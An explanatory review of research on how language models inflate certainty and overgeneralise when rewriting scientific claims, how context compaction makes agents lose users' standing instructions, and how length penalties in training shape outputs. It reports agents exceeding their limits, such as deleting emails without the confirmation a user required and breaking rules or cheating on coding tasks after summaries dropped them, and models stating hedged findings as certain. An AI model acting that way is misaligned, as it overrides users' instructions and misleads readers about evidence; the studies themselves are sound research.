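| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
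| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

Most of these changes are slight. If only clear differences count, the rates for news rewriting fall to between 4.3% and 15.6%. But a slight change can matter. For example, Gemini replaced "may be" with "is" when paraphrasing one paper's claim that the happiness of having a child may be strongest the first time.

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both the scientific findings and the X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific findings. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

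Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the scientific findings with the most certain quarter. Apart from GPT-5.4 nano, the models strengthened 50–75% of the uncertain findings and weakened only 20–50% of the confident ones. Some strengthening was expected, because a heavily hedged sentence has little room to become less certain. But a confident sentence has little room to become more certain, so the two effects should have roughly cancelled out.

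Larger models were not reliably better. On the news task, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 (46.1%) did no better than GPT-5.4 nano. Models commonly made findings sound more certain, but GPT-5.4 more often did the opposite. It made 15.1% of the findings sound more certain and, by subtraction, 31.0% sound less certain.

Repeated rewriting can make more claims sound surer than the original. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output for up to five rounds. For the scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. For the X-ray sentences, it kept growing, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made surer rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The X-ray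 sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings, so there were more hedges to remove, but Belem and colleagues didn't test whether that explains the difference.

### Holding length fixed

These rewrites could still have become surer because they became shorter, even without a word limit. Belem and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first was a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It used the change in length, the similarity in meaning, the model and the task to predict whether a rewrite would sound surer than its source. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer (a coefficient of −0.96), but so were news rewrites, even with length held constant (0.74).

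The size of these effects depends on details of the regression. If it was a logistic regression, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, asking for a news sentence roughly doubled the odds of a more certain claim at any given length. If it also measured the change in length as a fraction of the source, halving the length multiplied the odds by about 1.6, a smaller effect than asking for a news sentence.

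The second test, which is easier to interpret, used only rewrites within one word of the source's length. On the news task, several models still made about 45–55% of these findings sound surer. That is close to the rates for news rewrites of all lengths (49.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 48.6% for Gemini), so holding length fixed seems to have made little difference.

The match isn't perfect, because changing "may cause" to "causes" saves one word and would still pass. But the average finding was 29 words long and the model had no length limit, so it didn't need to save that word.

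Both tests show that models inflate certainty even when they don't shorten the text. No prompt set a strict length limit, so the tests can't show how much more inflation one would cause. Belem and colleagues also tested 500 whole abstracts, which the models either rephrased at about the same length or summarised in one sentence. Comparing the two tasks could have been a good test of the effect of length, but the main results combine them. Between 15.0% and 24.8% of the claims changed in certainty, depending on the model, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. People checked the judge's work on single sentences but have not done so for whole documents.

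### Summaries against plain-language rewrites

Du, Lu and Qu (2026) found in *Possible or Definite?* that concise summaries lost fewer hedges than rewrites that had to keep the meaning of the whole text, which suggests that lack of space is not the main cause of the loss. They labelled 9,184 diagnostic phrases in 1,200 hospital documents by how certain each one was, with separate levels for terms such as "likely", "possible" and "unclear". Three models then wrote a concise summary of each document for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient.

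The table covers only the findings that a model's text still mentioned. It shows how many kept their original level of certainty and how many became definite statements.

| Model | Same certainty, summary | Same certainty, patient version | Made definite, summary | Made definite, patient version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 34% | 42% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 39% | 38% | 43% |
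| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 38% | 38% | 43% |

All three models preserved certainty better in the summaries than in the patient versions. Du and colleagues suggest this is because clinicians expect hedged language, whereas a model writing for patients tends to simplify. The patient versions also left out more of the findings, so they may not have been much longer than the summaries. This comparison is therefore a weaker test of length than the one-word match.

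The overall rates are probably too high. More than a third of the labelled phrases were denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", and models are unlikely to have turned close to two in five of those into diagnoses. More likely, the software sometimes failed to recognise a reworded denial or hedge. Du and colleagues found their phrases with a fixed list of expressions, and human reviewers judged 82% of the extracted phrases to be correct. If they used the same list on the models' texts, everyday wording such as "we can't tell yet" could have counted as certain. That would lower the scores of the patient versions in particular, and may explain some of the gap between the two tasks.

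### Shortening without rewriting

Another way to separate the two explanations is to shorten a text by copying parts of it unchanged. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) did this in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, using transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. One model summarised each transcript, another copied out the sentences about health, and a retrieval system picked out relevant passages. They counted hedges as a share of all words, so the rate would stay the same if a method cut hedges and other words in the same proportion.

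In the summaries, the rate of conversational hedges (the Japanese equivalents of "maybe" or "I feel that") fell by roughly four-fifths. Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", became more common, but not enough to offset the loss. Neither rate changed significantly in the copied sentences, so the drop in hedging came from rewording the text rather than from cutting it down.

The retrieved passages also had fewer conversational hedges, although their formal hedges held steady. Selecting passages can therefore remove hedges too, perhaps by favouring the parts of a video where the speaker sounds most like a textbook.

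Summaries can also lose conversational hedges without losing meaning. The list included a word that Wake and colleagues translate as "kind of", which people often say out of habit rather than doubt. Words expressing certainty became rarer along with tentative ones, so the summaries read more like polished explanation than simply surer speech. This made misleading videos harder to catch. When another model judged whether each video was misleading, it wrongly passed one of the 64 misleading videos when given the full transcripts, nine when given the copied sentences and 32 when given the summaries. The summariser was a small model from 2024, so a current one might do better.

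### From the people in a study to people in general

A summary can also make a claim broader without making it sound more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries by ten models, the newest from early 2025. Of these summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it drew a broad conclusion and the source drew none. A conclusion was broad if it was about a whole category, was in the present tense or gave advice.

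One abstract in the study reported that disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs". In ChatGPT-4's summary, disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change". The present tense turns an experimental result into a general claim, and "individuals" extends it from the participants to anyone. Neither change was needed to save space, since "undermined participants' beliefs" is just as short.

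The results varied widely by model. These are the shares of 100 medical abstracts that four of the newer models overgeneralised, first when simply asked for a summary and then when told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |

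In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for the older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present, for every model and every prompt. With the simple request, for example, both figures for GPT-4 Turbo are 41 out of 200. This is probably because the definitions count a statement about a whole category only if it is in the present tense. The headline rates for these models therefore measure, in effect, changes of tense, and changing "reduced" to "reduces" does not make a summary shorter.

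Replacing a specific group with a whole category, which often saves words, was a little more common (51 out of 200 for GPT-4 Turbo). Some of those sources were already in the present tense, so their summaries didn't count as overgeneralised.

Many readers take a conclusion to apply more widely when it is in the present tense rather than the past. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people and two chatbots 18 research conclusions in different wordings and asked how widely each applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Conclusions in the past tense scored 0.36 points lower on average than general statements in the present tense, and hedged ones scored 0.30 lower. The effect of tense was larger for psychologists and biomedical researchers than for laypeople. Because the effect is modest overall, a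 rate of 71% shouldn't be read as 71% of summaries being badly wrong.

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared three chatbots' summaries with those that experts wrote for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions, but the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, those odds would mean that about 55% of the models' did. Condensing an article evidently doesn't force a writer to broaden its conclusions, though writers in a university press office might have done worse than these experts.

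The instruction to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they didn't test this. The instruction may also have led models to write longer summaries, which have more room for a broad conclusion, and the analysis didn't control for length. An instruction specifically about certainty does reduce certainty distortion, but doesn't eliminate it.

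### Asking for hedges can cost content

If models drop hedges so readily, a developer might tell them to hedge. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested how that instruction affects closed-book answers. Two small models answered 40 general questions, such as how vaccines protect against disease, with no length limit. Each model answered with and without an instruction to avoid definitive claims and use wording such as "may" or "evidence suggests".

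GPT-4o compared the two answers to each question and scored both from 1 to 10 on how thoroughly they covered the topic. The hedged answers scored 26.4% lower for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.8% lower for Qwen 2.5 7B. The answers had no length limit, so adding a few words of caution didn't require leaving anything else out.

The problem seems to extend beyond hedges. Asking for a professional tone lowered the scores by 12.6% and 20.2%, and banning commas lowered them by 31% and 71%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that training teaches chatbots a few templates for a thorough answer, and that a model gives a brief answer when an instruction rules those templates out. When models first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to obey a ban on commas or on the word "the", they kept far more of the original length than when they had to obey the ban from the start. This suggests they could write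 a full answer under the rule but didn't plan one. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues didn't try the two-step method with hedges.

A 26% lower score doesn't mean 26% fewer facts, and GPT-4o may have rated cautious prose as less thorough because of how it sounds. Human raters confirmed the losses from the bans on punctuation and words, but they didn't rate the hedged answers. The instruction also told the models to hedge everything, which is different from keeping the hedges a source already has. In a summary, hedging everything would be a poor remedy even if no content were lost, because it would weaken claims that the source states firmly.

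### Why models do this

Of the possible causes, researchers have tested length most directly, and it accounts for some of the inflation but not all of it.

Models may also drop hedges because they imitate journalists, though this can't be the whole explanation. Science reporters often drop hedges, and models have learned from a great deal of their writing. In Belem and colleagues' study, asking for a news sentence raised distortion for every model, by 26.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude and Gemini tended to adopt phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", which leave little room for doubt. But when the same judge compared the scientific findings with what human journalists had written about them, it found distortion in 23.9% of cases, about half the lowest rate for any of the five models. This comparison is rough, because the journalists had different instructions and may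 have known more about the studies. The models also distorted 37.5–64.0% of the findings when they were only paraphrasing.

The third possible explanation is preference training, in which people or other models rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters prefer confident answers, the model learns to sound confident. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which a preference for strong wording appeared after this kind of training. Peters and Chin-Yee also favour this explanation. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. A result from one model is weak evidence, though.

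Peters and colleagues asked people and chatbots which of four wordings best reported a treatment's success in a study. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement that the treatment "is" effective in 52% of its replies, while only 6% of people did. It explained in one reply that hedging "can dilute the message". Most people (64%) preferred "This study suggests", as did DeepSeek in 56% of its replies. Yet when people and chatbots rated real conclusions, they found the hedged ones slightly less credible than the bare ones. Raters could therefore reward confident answers even if they would choose a more careful wording when asked directly. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's choice in a survey doesn't show what it does in a summary, or how training shaped that choice.

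None of these studies tested whether preference training causes certainty distortion. The obvious experiment is to give the same sentences to a model before and after that training. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues made a similar comparison for their bans on punctuation and words. The untuned versions of three models showed only small and inconsistent losses, while the tuned versions showed large ones. This makes training a plausible cause of certainty distortion too, but the tuning included more than preference training, and shortening an answer is a different fault from making it sound more certain.

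Belem and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that a model strengthens claims that fit its own assessment of a finding, but they found no meaningful link between that assessment and the direction in which the model changed the certainty. The other was the randomness with which models normally choose words. Distortion increased when they turned that randomness off, so randomness alone doesn't explain it. Peters and Chin-Yee found the reverse for overgeneralisation, with the odds of a broad conclusion 76% lower at the least random setting. The two studies used different models and tasks, and a change of tense is a different error from a lost "may", so a setting that reduces one may not reduce the other.

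## What happens to a user's instructions when an agent's history is summarised?

When an agent's history grows too long, software has a model summarise it, and the agent continues from the summary without seeing the text it replaced. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "do not delete anything until I confirm", the agent may delete files without asking.

### From a full history to a summary

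A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit known as its context window. An agent's history includes the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of its actions, such as the contents of every file it has opened, so a long task can fill the window. Context compaction replaces that history with something shorter. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a typical version:

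1. The software counts the tokens in the history until they pass a threshold. Anthropic's default is 150,000 tokens, while a testing tool from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defaults to 90% of the window.
2. The model writes a summary of the history so far.
3. The software drops everything that came before the summary.
4. The agent continues from the summary and any new messages.

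Developers may start summarising before the window is full, because models tend to do worse as their input grows. Whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model in that session, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. Software could keep the full history, but it would then have to summarise all of it again for each request. In practice, the second summary usually builds on the first and can't restore what the first left out.

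### Why a summary drops side constraints

A side constraint is a user's standing instruction on how a task may be done. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email Sarah that the user will be late, and to show a draft before sending anything from now on. If the summary omits the second instruction, the agent can still email Sarah, but it may send messages the user hasn't approved.

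A side constraint limits a task roughly as a qualifier limits a claim. A summary that keeps "clean up the inbox" but drops "wait for my approval" is therefore misleading in the same way as a trial result reported without its warning.

Anthropic's default summarisation prompt invites models to leave out constraints, because it doesn't mention them. It gives the summary's purpose as "to provide continuity" and requests "the state, next steps, learnings etc." *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model writing such a summary favours what it needs to continue, such as the goal and the progress so far. It can continue without a prohibition, though not correctly. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the one used in that paper explicitly requested constraints that should persist, and the models still dropped many of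 them.

### The inbox experiment

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had started deleting emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. Wang and colleagues tested a similar request. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which ones to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool, and only the instruction stopped it from deleting emails.

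The software compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent a message that did not authorise a deletion, such as "Keep going". Wang and colleagues produced 20 histories and continued each with five different messages, making 100 sessions.

The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any session. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. When the scripted user repeated the original instruction in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

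The summaries used in 25 sessions included the instruction, and those used in 75 omitted it. The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions (8%) and 28 of the 75 (37%). In one case the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. A changed task might explain why repeating the instruction didn't always help. In one of the 13 failures, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

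The result is less precise than 100 sessions would normally give, because the sessions share 20 summaries, only five of which kept the instruction. Wang and colleagues also didn't let any agent continue past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some deletions might have happened even without it. But the message "Keep going" is unlikely to have caused the deletions by itself, since the agent had received it before compaction without deleting anything.

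### How often the instruction survives

To test more than one instruction, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, such as using metric units or never opening files in a confidential folder. They inserted each one at the start of long histories from ordinary chats, tasks involving tools, and online research. GPT-5.4 then checked whether the compacted text still stated the constraint. Its verdicts matched a human's in all 50 cases the human labelled.

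On average, 17% of the constraints survived, but this figure combines very different methods. In the published results, the four set-ups in which an open-weight model wrote the summary averaged about 9%, and GPT-5.4 mini averaged about 50%. Two methods that didn't write summaries kept almost none of the constraints. One of them keeps only the last five turns, so it had little chance of keeping an instruction given at the start.

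The table shows the percentage of constraints that survived with two models and two prompts. The Pi prompt, which the agent software OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences.

| Model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
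| GPT-5.4 mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

GPT-5.4 mini worked from histories of about 220,000 tokens instead of 100,000, so shorter histories don't explain its higher scores. The Pi prompt helped both models with tool use and research but not with chats.

The chats were unusual, however, because Wang and colleagues made each 100,000-token chat by joining about 128 separate conversations on related topics, with 257 user messages on average. A model might reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date by the last, even though it began "For the rest of this session". Most constraints also disappeared in the research histories, which are better evidence, at least for gpt-oss-120b, because each was a single continuous task.

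Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, along with the histories of agents that had worked on those problems. They tried six methods on these, not including GPT-5.4 mini, and none kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. But losing these constraints may often do little harm, perhaps because many of them ask for what a competent agent would do anyway. One method kept only 0.8% of them, yet a model working from its output still picked the option that followed the constraint 80% of the time when given two choices.

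### Length, placement and wording

Summaries kept constraints much more often when the history was shorter. At 10,000 tokens, the best rates for tool use reached about 90%. Longer histories produced only slightly longer summaries. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one, so the compression ratio fell from about 5% to 0.6%.

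A longer history also puts more text between the constraint and the request for a summary, and this distance seems to affect whether the constraint survives. The next table shows how often constraints survived in the tool-use histories with gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt.

| Where the user gave the constraint | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
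| Middle message | 70% | 57% |
| Last message | 81% | 80% |

Doubling the history made almost no difference when the constraint came last, just before the request for a summary. If tighter compression were the main problem, doubling the history should have had a clear effect on constraints in that position too.

A tight word limit can still cause a summary to omit a rule and the agent to break it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) varied the summary's word limit, using shorter histories in which a rule forbade something the user later requested. As the limit tightened from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule rose from 7% to 28%.

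Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to survive summarisation by changing how they word it. With Anthropic's prompt and the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded constraints. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised that to 22.0%, adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 18.5%, and adding both raised it to 24.1%. Repeating a constraint also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, with no further gain after about 30. Few users would want to repeat an instruction that often, and compacting earlier also has a drawback, because the agent would have to compact more times in a long session.

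### Whether the agent still obeys

A constraint can survive in a summary without affecting what the agent does, and an agent can comply by luck with one it has lost. Wang and colleagues therefore tested behaviour with two-choice questions. If the constraint was to use metric units, for example, the question might be how tall Mount Everest is, with one answer in metres and the other in feet. They then calculated effective retention:

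> effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) ÷ (compliance with the constraint added after the summary − compliance without the constraint)

When gpt-oss-120b summarised the tool-use histories with Anthropic's prompt, the model complied with the constraint 58.5% of the time after compaction. It complied 46.1% of the time if it had never received the constraint, and 98.3% if the constraint came straight after the summary. Effective retention, the share of the constraint's possible effect that the summary preserved, was therefore (58.5 − 46.1) ÷ (98.3 − 46.1), or 23.8%.

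Compaction doesn't explain all of the failures to follow the constraint. Even with the full history, including the constraint at the start, the model complied only 65.1% of the time. Two smaller models complied more often after compaction than with the full history (59.8% against 45.7% for Qwen3-30B), so keeping the full history isn't always safer.

The two-choice format probably understates how much compaction reduces compliance. For six of the constraints, Wang and colleagues instead let gpt-oss-120b write its own reply or call a tool. Among the replies clear enough to judge, the model complied in 73.4% of cases with the full history, 31.8% after compaction and 27.8% when it had never received the constraint.

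Chen's experiments show more directly that a missing rule can change what an agent does. Seven models from different developers never broke the rules while the rules were in context, but broke them in 30% of runs after compaction. Chen then edited summaries by hand for one of the models, GLM-5.1. It broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when Chen put them back.

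The model that writes the summary seems to matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction also weakened compliance with company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, far more than compliance with norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Chen deliberately used short summaries and always followed them with a forbidden request, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for everyday use.

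### Stronger models on longer tasks

Salle and colleagues tested more capable models on tasks that can take hours: reproducing the results of research papers, rebuilding existing programs from scratch, and training small language models. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest.

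The threshold did not measurably change the scores of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 out of 1 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely compacted. The main comparisons used only three papers, two programs and a few training tasks, usually with two runs per setting, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

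The summaries still lost important instructions. In the programming tasks, the first message set three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet, or submit work derived from the original. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth. Part of that rise may be because more of the later summaries came from GPT models, which compacted more often than Claude and kept fewer of the rules.

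| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. A model found 269 constraints that still applied when the software compacted the history, and 81% of them survived in the next summary. Summaries lost 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change or do. A second judge model counted 24.5% of all constraints as lost, rather than 19%, but found the same broad pattern across the three types.

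It's less clear how often these losses lead an agent to break a rule. In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). In the programming tasks, they broke dropped rules about twice as often as preserved ones, but both rates were below 1%. Both differences could be due to chance. Compaction also can't explain most of Claude's cheating, since 10 of its 12 offending runs broke a rule before the first summary.

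### What the agent can read again

The two studies report survival rates of 17% and 81%, partly because they counted different things. Salle and colleagues' 81% includes specifications of what to build, which are part of the task rather than side constraints. They also used real conversations, whereas Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction into each history and mostly tested smaller models. For a current coding agent, the losses of just over a third for working instructions and limits are probably a better guide than the 17% survival rate.

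The steady scores and the missing rules are easier to reconcile. An agent that forgets how far it has got with a program can check its files, but it can't look up a ban on using the internet if the ban appeared only in the conversation. Most benchmarks give an agent a fixed goal and a disk to save its work on, then grade the work, so they can miss the loss of a rule. When Salle and colleagues scored rule-breaking runs as zero, average scores fell as the number of compactions rose, although runs with more compactions were also longer and few of them broke a rule.

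Saving an instruction helps only if the agent later reads it. Salle and colleagues wrote the whole history to a file and told the agent where to find it, which didn't improve scores. They didn't report whether this preserved the rules, but an agent that no longer knows about a rule has little reason to search for it.

Software can avoid this problem by reloading certain text automatically. After compaction, Anthropic's Claude Code rereads up to five recently modified files. It also reloads the instructions in a project's main CLAUDE.md file, where Anthropic advises users to put rules that must last. Rules that load only when the agent works on particular files are summarised with everything else. Chen's results support this approach. Compaction did not raise the violation rate when a rule was in a system message that the software preserved, but it raised the rate by 50 percentage points when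 the same rule was a standing instruction from the user.

Other products keep some of the conversation itself. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option that keeps recent turns word for word. *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent resumes with a summary and up to 20,000 tokens of the user's most recent messages. The inbox instruction would probably have survived under that rule, since the user's messages were short and nearly all of the 100,000 tokens came from emails. Neither study tested this design. Users may also find it harder to check whether a summary still contains an instruction, because OpenAI encrypts the summaries that its own servers produce.

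## What do length penalties in training remove?

A length penalty lowers the training reward for longer outputs. Unlike a word limit in a prompt, it changes the model itself, so it can shorten answers for people who never asked for brevity. Developers adopted penalties because other parts of training had made models write too much.

Preference training was one cause of long answers. Developers often score answers with a reward model, a separate model trained on people's ratings to predict how good an answer is. Reward models often give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). *A Long Way to Go* (2023) was an early study of this link. The first remedies were to estimate how much of a score came from length and subtract it, or to add a length penalty to preference training.

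Developers of newer reward models chose training data to remove this bias, but some of their models now have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length, but none of the five did. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Training with such a reward model could shorten answers even without an explicit length penalty.

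Reasoning models became wordy for a different reason. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times, software rewards correct final answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The reward does not penalize length. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, report that models trained this way tend to write far more than they need. In an example from *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), a model reached the correct answer and then checked it seven more times.

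### How a penalty can discourage a correct answer

Peng and colleagues describe a basic penalty for reasoning models:

> reward = 1 − γ × length in tokens, if the final answer is correct
>
> reward = 0, if the final answer is wrong

Suppose γ, a small constant, is 0.0001 and the model attempts a problem four times. Training compares each attempt with the group's mean, which is 0.475.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus the mean | The same with no penalty |
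|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.8 | +0.325 | +0.25 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | +0.225 | +0.25 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 0.4 | −0.075 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.475 | −0.75 |

Training makes attempts that score above the mean more likely and those that score below it less likely. The penalty therefore causes training to discourage the longest attempt, even though it is correct, and to discourage the wrong attempt less than it otherwise would.

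Problems that need long answers make this worse. With the same constant, a correct answer of more than 10,000 tokens earns less than zero, so the model would score higher with a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model used in many of these experiments, averaged about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a hard maths competition for American school students. Developers can choose a smaller constant, but Peng and colleagues point out that one small enough for hard problems does little to reduce padding on easy ones.

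A reward for brevity can make outputs longer. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) describes training that favoured short outputs whether or not they were correct. At first, Qwen3-4B's reasoning became shorter without becoming less accurate. Later, the average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers grew longer.

### Gentler penalties

One remedy is to give length its own baseline, averaged over the correct attempts only. In the example, that average is 3,667 tokens. The wrong attempt has no length deduction, so including it lowers the average, and training in effect compares the longest attempt with 2,750 tokens. The longest attempt then loses 0.325 for its length, more than the 0.25 it gained by being correct. Compared with 3,667 tokens, it would lose only 0.233 and keep a slightly positive signal. Peng and colleagues make this change and also multiply the deduction by the share of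 attempts that succeeded, so the deduction almost vanishes on hard problems.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) also scales the penalty to difficulty, but applies it only to the last 2,000 tokens before a limit of 16,000. A correct answer of 15,000 tokens normally loses 0.5 in reward, but it loses only about 0.06 if just one attempt in eight at the problem was correct.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, treat length as a sign of difficulty. They give correct answers a bonus for brevity that shrinks as answers get longer. In one setting, cutting an answer from 600 tokens to 300 adds about 0.07 to the reward, while cutting one from 10,000 to 7,000 adds less than 0.01.

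Other methods try to penalise only the redundant part of the reasoning. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) locate the sentence that first reaches the correct answer and give less credit to whatever follows it, depending on how much re-checking it contains. They also apply a length penalty, but never let it make the training signal for a correct answer negative.

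Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide a model's reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, they measure how likely the model is to give the correct answer. If the whole output is longer than the typical correct one, they assign most of the penalty to the steps that helped least.

The simplest method is truncation, which stops an output at a fixed length and gives it no reward if it hasn't finished. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) set the limit at 4,000 tokens and changed the rest of the training rather than the penalty.

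The table shows how most of these methods affected DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. MATH is a set of moderately difficult problems. Peng and colleagues tested on AIME 2025, and the others used AIME 2024. The starting scores differ partly because the researchers used different test settings.

| Method | MATH accuracy (%) | MATH length | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic penalty, tested by Peng and colleagues | 85.0 → 84.3 | −34% | 21.9 → 23.3 | −16% |
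| Separate baseline and difficulty scaling, Peng and colleagues | 85.0 → 86.2 | −30% | 21.9 → 26.5 | −21% |
| Fading bonus, Ling and colleagues | 82.9 → 85.1 | −34% | 27.7 → 33.7 | −15% |
| Less credit for re-checking, Tan and colleagues | 84.6 → 87.2 | −43% | 30.2 → 30.8 | −36% |
| Penalty per step, Li and colleagues | 83.4 → 86.5 | −67% | 26.7 → 33.9 | −61% |
| Truncation, Liu and colleagues | 84.3 → 87.0 | −70% | 29.8 → 34.4 | −79% |

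The higher scores may partly reflect the extra maths practice the model got in training, rather than any benefit of shorter reasoning. A fairer comparison is with a model given similar training without a length penalty. In Tan and colleagues' tests, that model scored 33.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 30.8% for the one trained to reason more briefly. In Peng and colleagues' tests, it scored 25.0% on AIME 2025, which was between the scores for the basic penalty and their own method. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

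The basic penalty reduced accuracy most on the easiest problems, which still need some working. On GSM8K's school maths problems, it cut the model's average output from 1,683 tokens to 421, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. For a version of the model trained with more reinforcement learning, average output fell to 224 tokens and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. Peng and colleagues' own method avoided both losses. Ling and colleagues' method cut a larger model's GSM8K answers from 1,629 tokens to 218, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%.

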